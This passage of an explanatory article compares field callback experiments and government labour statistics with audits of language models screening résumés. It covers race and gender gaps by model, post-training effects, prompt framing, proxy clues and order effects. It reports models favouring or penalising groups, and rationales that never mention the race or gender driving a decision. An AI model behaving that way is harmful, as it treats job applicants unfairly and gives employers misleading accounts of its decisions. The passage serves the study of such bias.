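A callback experiment also can't measure the wage that comes with an offer. Bias in hiring and bias in pay may substitute for each other. Neumark and Rich point out that a prejudiced employer who was free to pay Black workers less would have less reason to turn them away. Minimum wages and equal-pay laws limit such pay discrimination, and may shift it into hiring.

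Job seekers can also avoid some of the bias that experiments record, because they need only one job and can take it with an employer who doesn't discriminate. A few companies accounted for much of the racial gap at large employers, so applying elsewhere could help considerably. But longer searches take more time and money, and the less biased employers may offer worse jobs or be further away.

Early losses can also build up over a career. Suppose two people leave school with the same ability and the same résumé. One has a Black-sounding name, gets fewer callbacks and spends longer out of work. By the age of 30, that person has two years less experience. An experimenter would give both the same experience and might find the 3.2-point gap of the newspaper experiment. But each year of experience added about 0.4 points there, so the real callback gap between these two people would be about 4.0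 points. The extra 0.8 points come from earlier discrimination, although today's employer sees only a shorter work history.

A screening tool could ignore names and still reproduce those 0.8 points by preferring the longer work history. It would pass a model audit, because the auditor would give both applicants the same history. The preference may also be defensible if experience predicts performance in the job. Equal treatment of identical résumés therefore doesn't undo the effects of past discrimination on people's actual résumés.

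### The official figures

US government statistics reflect the combined effect of all these steps and of differences in schooling, occupation, location, family responsibilities and much else. The unemployment figures below are for November and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The pay figures are median weekly earnings of full-time workers in the third quarter, from the Bureau's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026).

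| Measure | Lower-paid or higher-unemployment group | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Black, 6.4% | White, 3.5% | 1.83 |
| Pay, women and men | Women, $1,127 | Men, $1,352 | 0.83 |
| Pay, Black and White men | Black men, $1,040 | White men, $1,394 | 0.75 |
| Pay, Black and White women | Black women, $994 | White women, $1,137 | 0.87 |

A year earlier, unemployment was 8.2% for Black workers and 3.9% for White workers, so the gap shrank from 4.3 points to 2.9 in twelve months. Employers' bias is unlikely to have fallen by a third in that time, especially since racial discrimination in North America shows no systematic link with unemployment.

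### Why the two kinds of gap don't convert

Unemployment depends on how often people lose jobs as well as on how quickly they find them. Let $u$ be a group's unemployment rate, $s$ the share of its workers who become unemployed each month, and $f$ the share of its unemployed who find work. When unemployment is steady, as many people become unemployed as find jobs, so $s(1-u) = fu$, and $u/(1-u) = s/f$. Comparing Black and White workers gives

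$$\frac{u_B/(1-u_B)}{u_W/(1-u_W)} = \frac{s_B}{s_W} \times \frac{f_W}{f_B}$$

The left side was 1.89 in November. White workers might have found jobs 1.89 times as fast as Black workers while both groups lost jobs at the same rate, or Black workers might have lost jobs 1.89 times as often while both groups found them at the same rate. The unemployment rates fit both explanations equally well, and any mixture of the two that multiplies to 1.89.

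The equation's result depends on which experiment's ratio is put into it. If the large employers' callback ratio of 1.09 carried over to job finding, Black workers would have to lose jobs 1.73 times as often as White workers. With the newspaper experiment's 1.50, they would have to lose them 1.26 times as often. With the pooled experiments' job-offer ratio of 2.45, they would have to lose them less often than White workers. The results conflict because none of these ratios measures how fast people find work, which also depends on how many applications they send and where they send them.

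Some people also give up looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks (apart from those waiting to return after a layoff). Discrimination that discourages people from looking could therefore lower a group's unemployment rate. The pay figures leave out people without jobs, so if discrimination shuts a group's lowest earners out of work, the median pay of those still working goes up.

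A callback gap and a labour-market gap are measured in different units, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much of the labour-market gap comes from skills or choices. A callback gap of 2 points means 2 fewer callbacks per 100 applications, while an unemployment gap of 2.9 points means 2.9 more people out of work per 100 in the labour force, so the difference of 0.9 isn't a percentage of anything. Even if the units matched, the remainder would include discrimination at interviews and in pay, as well as differences in experience caused by earlier discrimination.

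For women, the callback gap and the pay gap can point in opposite directions. Employers in the experiments that Galos and Coppock analysed slightly favoured women on average, but women's median weekly pay was about 17% below men's in the latest quarter and about 18% below in Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025. Subtracting the callback gap from the pay gap would therefore leave an unexplained gap larger than the pay gap itself.

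## The same experiment run on language models

To run a correspondence experiment on a language model, researchers put the vacancies, résumés and names in a prompt instead of sending them to an employer. Gao and colleagues came closest to copying a field experiment, the one with 108 large employers. The oldest of their 14 models favoured White names and men. The 13 newer models either favoured Black names and women or showed no clear preference. But other teams found that the oldest model favoured women, which makes the apparent change between generations less certain.

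### Replacing the employer with a prompt

The audit had five steps.

1. Gao and colleagues sampled 6,007 entry-level American job postings from a commercial database, matching the mix of firms in the large-employer experiment.
2. They generated four pairs of applicants for each posting. The two applicants in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, and names from the lists that Bertrand and Mullainathan and Kline and colleagues had used. After dropping postings with missing information, they had 24,024 pairs.
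3. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview with one applicant.
4. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so that the same question should always get the same answer.
5. To test gender, they made each applicant a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman in turn, and compared men with women of the same race. This gave 48,048 pairs per model.

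The names and the rules for building résumés come directly from the field experiments, but the decision is different. Employers can interview only a limited number of applicants, whereas the prompt doesn't limit how many a model can accept. The large employers called back about 24% of applicants, while the models' callback rates ranged from 13% to 91%.

A model also reads every application, but employers may not. Suppose employers open only half of their applications, and favour White names by 4 percentage points among those they open. A field experiment would record a gap of only 2 points, but the callback ratio would be unaffected. This is another reason not to compare models with employers on percentage points alone.

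For each posting, the models received only the firm, job title, location and date, whereas an employer would also know what the work involved and what qualifications it required. This is a weakness if Neumark is right that the direction of a gap can depend on how strong the résumés are for the job, because neither the researchers nor the models had much information to judge that strength.

Language models, however, are easy to test repeatedly. Kline and colleagues could send each company only about 1,000 applications, so their estimate of any single company's gap was rough. Gao and colleagues measured each model's racial gap to within 0.5 points. But the employers' average covers 108 companies and many recruiters, while an audit of one model with one prompt is more like a very thorough test of a single recruiter.

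### What the 14 models did

The table shows both sets of results. Positive gaps favour White names or men, and negative gaps favour Black names or women. An asterisk marks a gap that remains statistically significant after correcting for testing many models at once.

| Model | Released | Callback rate, race test | White minus Black, points | Callback rate, gender test | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
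| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | 91% | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | 25% | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | 57% | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | 35% | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | 51% | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | 45% | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 45% | −0.68* |
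| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | 46% | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | 46% | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | 49% | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 81% | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | 53% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | 65% | −0.67* |

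(The article dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, apparently a slip for 2025.)

Of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo, seven favoured Black names by the stricter standard and six showed no clear gap. Nine of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women.

Most of the later models' racial gaps are small. In the threshold model, Llama-3.1-8B's gap corresponds to a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations in favour of Black names, roughly the same size as the large employers' bias against them. The shift is about 0.04 for GLM-5.1 and less than 0.03 for the other later models. The largest gender gap is Claude 3 Haiku's. It accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations, whereas the large employers treated men and women equally on average.

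Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across model generations, but only one of their models dates from 2023, so the audit would not have detected it if another company's model from that year had favoured Black names. They also suggest that models have since moved toward neutrality, because OpenAI's went from favouring White names to favouring Black names to no clear gap. Other companies' models don't follow this pattern, and the newest model in the audit, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

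The researchers also report that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, and they take this as a sign that one change in training caused both. In their published figures, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models with results for both. Without GPT-3.5-turbo, it is about −0.1, so the results for the newer models don't support a common cause.

The callback rate for GPT-oss-120b is also puzzling. It was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the researchers built the applicants in the same way, and they don't explain the difference. If the higher rate is correct for both tests, only about 13% of the accepted applicants would have lost their callback after a change of name, not the 40% or more that the lower rate implies.

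### Other audits of GPT-3.5

Other researchers have tested GPT-3.5, and their results make it a shaky starting point for a story about generations.

*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) summarises an audit in which An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned work experience, education and skills at random, and used names to signal race and gender. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 on average scored Black women 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

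If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, as about 35% of applicants did, these differences would make Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely to advance than White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. If the four groups were equal in size, women would be about 2.3 points more likely to advance than men. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the same model family favoured men by 1.9 points.

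Both audits show a racial advantage for White applicants. Averaged over men and women, it would be about 0.6 points at that cutoff using GPT-3.5's scores, compared with 2.1 in Gao and colleagues' audit. GPT-3.5's scores favored White men over Black men, but slightly favored Black women over White women. At the large employers, by contrast, the racial gap was larger among women than among men.

An and colleagues report that all five of their models favoured women and that most gave lower scores to Black men. They tested GPT-3.5 and four newer models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. Gao and colleagues later tested different models and didn't report racial gaps for men and women separately, so their results don't directly contradict these findings. Even a model with no overall racial gap could disadvantage Black men.

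*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, reported a different result using real applications. The researchers obtained applications for teaching jobs from a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for a man and one for a woman in each of four racial or ethnic groups, by changing the names, titles and pronouns and replacing the applicant's college. Eight models then rated each version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

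The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5's gaps were about average. To test whether GPT-3.5 was responding to the district's racially diverse schools, the researchers substituted the name of a mostly White district in West Virginia, but the pattern remained.

Gaebler and colleagues also checked whether the models detected the signals, which field researchers can't do with employers, by asking each model for the applicant's race and gender. Most gave the intended answer more than 90% of the time. The models could also infer both quite accurately after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues. So a tool that hides names from the model could pass a correspondence test and still treat applicants differently by race, using whatever clues remain in the text.

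In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models 120 real résumés from 24 fields, under different names or with different pronouns. They asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Averaged over all models, women were about 14% more likely to be recommended for hiring than men with identical résumés. In the basic test with men's and women's names, though, the difference was statistically significant in only two of six models, one of them GPT-3.5.

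Most of the models rated women as more qualified but offered them less money. Across all fields the difference was less than 3 cents on the dollar. The largest gap was 11 cents, in one model's offers for consulting jobs. A company that audits only callbacks would miss this pay gap. The article is from 2026 but reports work from a 2024 thesis on models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, so its results don't cover recent models.

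This is how the four audits compare on GPT-3.5:

| Audit | Task | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to an interview | Favoured White names | Favoured men |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Marked down Black men, slightly favoured Black women over White women | Favoured women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating of teachers from 1 to 5 | Favoured minority applicants | Favoured women |
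| Gerszberg and colleagues | Yes or no to hiring | Not tested | Favoured women |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, so some results may conflict because the teams tested different ones. That can't explain every conflict, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits of the same version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. Differences in the tasks and résumés probably matter too.

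Older audits can still show what worried people when employers first tried these tools. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, list Lippens's audit of ChatGPT among several that found penalties against minority applicants. Lippens had an early version of the chatbot rate applicants in 34,560 combinations of vacancy and CV. Ethnicity affected the ratings more than gender did, mainly in jobs with good conditions or greater language demands. Gender mattered in jobs that were unusual for the applicant's sex. Lippens attributed these effects to stereotypes in the model's training text, which was the natural explanation at the time but fits the later results badly.

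### Newer models

Findings are more consistent for models released since 2024. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases in six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on three tasks, one of which was hiring. All 22 of the gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 of the racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. These counts show only the direction of the biases, and some models account for several of them.

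Vohra and Ravikiran tested Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appear to be the most recent models in a hiring audit. They put each of 12 résumés under 40 different names and asked every model whether to shortlist the applicant. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants. The rate was 0.2 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points higher to 0.2 points lower.

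The models' gap of 0.2 points is much smaller than the large employers' gap, but the narrow interval makes it look more reassuring than it is. The five models judged 600 Black-named applications between them, so the gap amounts to about one decision. With only 12 résumés, there may also have been hardly any borderline applicants for bias to affect. The models' ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, a more sensitive measure, were 0.05 points higher for Black names, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for all 36 comparisons.

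No published hiring audit appears to cover the generation after these models, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The gaps in Gao and colleagues' audit differ so much between models from the same company that an employer can't assume a newer model behaves like its predecessors.

### Does post-training explain the change?

The most common explanation for the newer pattern is that developers overcorrect in post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. On this account, the base model, which has only learned to predict text, picks up society's biases from that text. Developers then train it against discrimination so heavily that it favours the groups they meant to protect.

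Gao and colleagues suggest something like this, An and colleagues list it as a likely mechanism, and Gerszberg and colleagues offer it as speculation, but none of them tested it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* notes that a clean test would compare a base model with its post-trained version. Two other teams have made that comparison.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models. They generated résumés for 177 occupations and had each model choose between two candidates with different qualifications, 70,800 times. Each résumé stated the candidate's race, gender and disability status, and no names were used.

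Post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large. The table shows how much each characteristic changed the log odds that the model would choose a candidate, before and after post-training.

| Characteristic | Base models | Post-trained models | Times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
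| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 4.3 |
| Grades one standard deviation higher | +0.142 | +0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills for the job | +0.088 | +0.295 | 3.4 |

Qualifications also counted for 3.4 to 4.5 times as much after post-training. The base models chose almost at random, so nothing on the résumé had much effect, and post-training made nearly everything matter more. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as 1.2 extra years of education in the base models and 1.3 in the post-trained ones. Being Black helped as much as 0.9 extra years before post-training and 1.0 after. Relative to grades, both advantages grew by more than 40%, so post-training probably raised the weight of race and gender relative to qualifications, but by far less than fivefold.

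The base models also leaned slightly toward women and Black candidates. This counts against the first claim of the overcorrection explanation, that base models favour White men before post-training reverses the preference.

The absolute size of the effect still matters to applicants, since an employer would use the post-trained model. Across all 20 post-trained models in the experiment, women were chosen over equally qualified men about 53% of the time, and Black candidates were chosen over equally qualified White candidates 52% of the time.

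In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) ran a similar comparison on ten other pairs of models, all released in 2025 or later. They also had each model choose between two applicants, but signalled race and gender only through names from the large-employer experiment. Post-training moved the models' choices toward Black names by just 1.5 percentage points on average, and toward women's names by 1.1 points.

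Even the 1.5 points came mostly from two models. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 chose applicants about 7 points less often when they had Black names, and post-training brought both gaps close to zero. In these models, post-training seems to have removed a bias against Black applicants rather than created one in their favour. Without them, the average change in the racial gap was almost zero. The change for women also shrank, to 0.5 points, when its most extreme model was excluded, but it remained statistically significant.

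In the same experiment, an applicant's match with the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. Race, gender and age together explained 1.5% before post-training and 1.6% after. These models therefore became better at reading résumés without becoming noticeably more sensitive to the applicant's race, gender or age.

The two experiments even seem to disagree about the same family of models, Olmo 3, whose developer publishes versions from different stages of training. Wang and colleagues found that post-training pushed the model's internal calculations toward choosing a candidate labelled as Black. Bone and colleagues found that the base model favoured Black names by 2 points and that the advantage disappeared in the first stage of post-training, when the model learns from example answers.

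The most likely reason is that one experiment used explicit labels and the other used names. Post-training data include many conversations that discuss race and gender openly, so a model may learn to react to those words more than to a name like Latoya or Brad. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also found that the hiring biases it studied worked through explicit labels. But nobody seems to have run both versions on the same base and post-trained models, and the two experiments also differ in their résumés and most of their models. The experiment with names is the better guide for an employer whose applicants give their names but don't state their race.

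The evidence that post-training favours women is somewhat stronger. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) measured how often models made an invented worker a woman when writing about them. The odds were 2.3 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training and 3.1 times after the last. Words for women outnumbered words for men in the training examples by only 7.7%, too little to explain the change. The paper didn't test hiring, and assuming that a worker is a woman is different from preferring to hire one.

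Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in Olmo 3's training examples. Among about 110,000 examples meant to teach safe behaviour, those containing arguments for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. Disabled candidates were also the ones the models penalised. This fits the idea that models learn to favour groups whose equal standing is defended in their training data. But the comparison covers only three groups in one model's data, and many other differences between disability, race and gender could produce the same ordering. Researchers could test the idea properly by adding or removing such examples and retraining the model.

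None of this explains why GPT-3.5-turbo behaved differently from its successors in Gao and colleagues' audit. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so if post-training is the reason, the content of that training must have changed between 2023 and 2024. The matched pairs can't show whether it did, because all of those models date from 2024 or later. OpenAI could investigate by comparing its base models and training data from the two periods, but it has not published either.

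## How the test set-up changes the bias a model shows

The same model can look almost unbiased in one test and heavily biased in another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave Mistral Small 24B a short prompt and found a gap of 2 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. When they added a description of the employer, the gap grew to nearly 12 points. The first gap is about as large as the racial gap at the big American employers, which favours white applicants, and the second is several times larger. Gao and colleagues warn that a model's bias depends on how an employer prompts it. A company therefore needs a figure from a test that resembles its own use of the model.

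### Company details and a higher bar

Karvonen and Marks used about 120 real résumés from people in information technology. They gave each résumé to seven models under the names of a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about equal opportunity. With the simplest prompts, all seven models had average racial gaps of 2 points or less.

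The researchers then added a real company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page about its culture. In a further version, they told the models that the company had more than 200 applicants, could interview only 10 and wanted roughly the top 10%.

The table shows results for Meta, the owner of Facebook, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black names. The last column uses the threshold model to estimate what would have happened if the bias had stayed the same and only the bar had risen.

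| Model | White acceptance rate, before and after | Gap before | Gap after | Gap expected from the higher bar alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adding company details* | | | | |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86% to 34% | 2.0 | 11.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% to 48% | −0.7 | 10.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% to 63% | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% to 45% | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% to 56% | 1.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
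| *Adding the top-10% rule to company details* | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% to 58% | 2.7 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% to 43% | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78% to 18% | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

(In the last three rows, the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering.)

The top-10% rule widened the gap in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini. The lower acceptance rate explains about a third of the increase in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost none of it in Gemini. GPT-4o's gap hardly changed under the rule, but its callback ratio rose from 1.05 to 1.26 in favour of Black names, so an auditor who looked only at ratios would report a sharp rise in bias.

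These estimates assume that the models' scores follow a bell curve. If many of the résumés were about equally good, a higher cut-off could fall in the middle of that group, and a small bias would change more decisions than estimated. But Gao and colleagues' newer models mostly accepted around half of applicants and had racial gaps of about 3 points at most, so accepting about half of applicants doesn't produce a large gap by itself. Researchers could settle this by having a model score every résumé once and then moving the cut-off without changing the prompt.

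The models also didn't apply the rule as written. They accepted between 20% and 62% of candidates on average, probably because each prompt contained only one résumé, so a model couldn't compare candidates to pick the best tenth. Claude Sonnet 4 instead rejected nearly everyone, so the researchers had to relax the rule to test that model.

Whenever company details or the top-10% rule produced a bias, it favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the bias remained about as large when they deleted that language. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced a bias in the same direction, but it also included language welcoming people of varied backgrounds. A stronger test would use a company description that never mentions diversity.

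The wording of the instruction against bias also changed the gap, but not in a way an employer could predict. When the instruction forbade favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them, the gap on the Meta prompt was 4 points for Mistral and 11 for Gemini. When it told the models to check for hidden assumptions, the gap was 15 points for Mistral and 5 for Gemini. The published results all include one of these instructions, so there is no way to tell from them whether such instructions reduce the bias or add to it.

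A recruiter who read the models' explanations would not have noticed the overall pattern of bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for mentions of race or gender, had GPT-4o check them too, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams and described a career in military IT as transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies. Some of the 63 changes may have been random.

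The prompts were less realistic than the paper's title suggests. They told the models that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT roles in three cities and described its culture at length but, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, listed no duties or required skills. Without requirements to check a résumé against, a model has less information to judge by, and the name may influence it more. An and colleagues, who did include job descriptions, found gaps of only one or two points, though mostly in older models. The 12-point gap is therefore weak evidence of the size of bias in real hiring, but much better evidence that a model can pass a simple audit and still be biased in use.

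### Comparing applicants or scoring them one at a time

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two applicants for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women. When Rozado had the models rate each résumé separately from 1 to 10, women's average rating was higher by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no single model showed a significant difference.

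Rozado's explanation is that separate ratings can hide a bias that comparisons reveal. But forced choices between closely matched résumés also exaggerate a small bias, while a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10 gives many applicants the same rating. For an employer that scores hundreds of applicants separately, separate ratings are a better guide to a model's bias than forced choices.

The order of the résumés mattered more than gender. The models chose the first applicant listed 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models had a significant preference for that position. Each name appeared once in each position, so this preference did not favour either sex, but it reduced the measured gender bias. If a model picks the first applicant automatically in 40% of comparisons and picks the woman in 60% of the rest, women win only 56% overall, because the automatic choices split evenly between men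 and women.

*Models sometimes favor the résumé they see last.* In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four models compared a stronger résumé with a weaker one, and all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them chose the weaker résumé more than half the time when it came second. With four résumés, the strongest did best in last place. A company can remove any systematic advantage by shuffling the order, but the individual choices will be just as arbitrary.

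The result of an audit can depend on whether the model is allowed to declare a tie. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They compared résumés that hinted at different ethnic backgrounds with versions without the section containing those hints. When forced to choose, most models picked whichever résumé came first. They also tended to prefer résumés with the extra section, even when its content was ethnically neutral. In comparisons with Anglo-Australian applicants, forced choices produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, about half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

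Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 figure an artifact of the test. They are right if the tool being audited can report a tie. If the tool must choose, real applicants lose out because of whatever breaks the tie, so the auditor should also force a choice and test the résumés in both orders.

### Clues that remain without names

Gaebler and colleagues found that models could often infer race and gender after names and other obvious clues were removed. Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue by adding membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to signal a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a White one. On the Meta prompt, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured applicants from the Black colleges by 7.6 points.

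The colleges differ in more than race, so the researchers tried to remove the models' sense of race directly. While a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts about Black and White people to find the direction, $u$, in which they differed most clearly. They then changed each activation $v$ to

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

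where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. Every applicant then has the same neutral value along that direction. They did the same for gender.

Although the researchers had found the direction using other texts, the change reduced the college gap to about 1 point in Mistral and 2 in Gemma, now in favour of the White colleges. This suggests that the models had been reacting largely to race. The method also kept the name-based gaps below 2.5 points. But on the Meta prompt, it raised Gemma's acceptance rate from 54% to 67%, higher than either racial group's rate before the change, so it did more than cancel a racial preference. It also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which customers of closed models such as GPT and Claude don't have.

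Hobbies and languages on a résumé can reveal as much about an applicant as the college they attended. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, researchers in Singapore added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with different groups to résumés without names. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone. It did little better than chance at identifying gender from languages, but identified it almost perfectly from the other details. Human volunteers who saw all the clues did about as well as the models.

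The 18 models in that experiment tended to favour clues associated with Chinese and White men, and to put Indian and Malay applicants lowest. So the preference for minorities found in recent American audits does not hold everywhere. But some of the clues might be relevant to the work. The researchers left out jobs that required a particular language, but an employer might still value Mandarin because about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese.

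Chen and Xiao removed that complication by listing only English on every résumé. Their 620 résumés, for professional jobs in Sydney, differed only in a few sentences about community work and interests. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faintest.

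Recognising an applicant's background did not noticeably affect the models' scores. Any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. The shortlisting results are less informative, because most of the models shortlisted everyone. A model that can infer an applicant's background does not necessarily use it, so an employer that removes names should test whether the remaining clues change the tool's decisions.

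### Whether the model can recognise a better applicant

A tool that chose applicants at random would have no callback gap, but it would be useless. Most bias audits would not reveal that flaw, because they give the model equally qualified applicants. Castleman and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could recognise a better-qualified applicant.

Researchers used language models to write a résumé that met the requirements of each of 186 real job advertisements. They made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications and a stronger version by adding one to three preferred ones. To create pairs with equal qualifications, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications.

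The table shows how often five models gave the right answer. For equal pairs, the right answer was to decline to choose. The first two columns use résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4, which were slightly harder to judge than those written by Gemini. The last column covers software engineering jobs.

| Model | Picked the better résumé, one qualification apart | Picked the better résumé, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
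|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 86% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 76% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 73% | 18% |

When Llama 3.3 didn't pick the better résumé, it nearly always declined to choose, so a recruiter could still step in. When Llama 3.1 didn't pick the better résumé, it usually picked the worse one. Good applicants would lose interviews because of these errors, even though Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 3.3 on the hardest pairs.

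Poor judgment can also hide bias. Suppose a model raises one group's scores by 0.1 standard deviations of applicants' quality and accepts 10% of the other group. If it measures quality perfectly, the callback gap is 1.9 percentage points. If its scores contain random errors with twice the standard deviation of quality, the gap is only 0.8 points. The preference is the same in both cases, but the less accurate model looks fairer because its decisions depend more on chance. An auditor should therefore report how much a useful qualification changes the callback rate, alongside the effect of the name.

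Castleman and colleagues found demographic differences mainly when applicants were equally qualified. When one applicant was better qualified, the models' mistakes favoured each group at similar rates. Among equally qualified applicants whose résumés indicated race and gender through awards or memberships, the models wrongly preferred White men 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. These differences would matter most to employers with many near-identical applicants.

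The validity scores are probably too high. On real résumés, the models picked the better applicant 9 percentage points less often on average. The test also assumes that someone with an extra listed qualification is the better candidate, which can't be checked because none of these résumés belongs to a person whose work anyone could observe.

### Preferences formed over repeated decisions

The audits so far looked for preferences a model already had. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could develop new preferences while hiring. They adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. The player fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city, choosing each time among applicants from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The jobs range from doctor to janitor. After each choice, the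 player learns whether the hire succeeded, and the goal is to make as many successful hires as possible. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

A player who hires a Tufa doctor will probably see the hire succeed, and may then keep choosing Tufa doctors without finding out that the other groups are just as good. Wu and colleagues measured the result with a stratification index:

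$$SI = 2 - \bar{H}$$

$\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the groups' jobs, which measures how evenly each group is spread over the four types of job. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly, 1 if each is split equally between two types, and 2 if each is confined to one type. Fair random choices score about 0.25, because with only 40 hires, chance leaves some unevenness.

People scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 1.79. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more strictly than their predecessors, even though they did better on a standard test of social bias.

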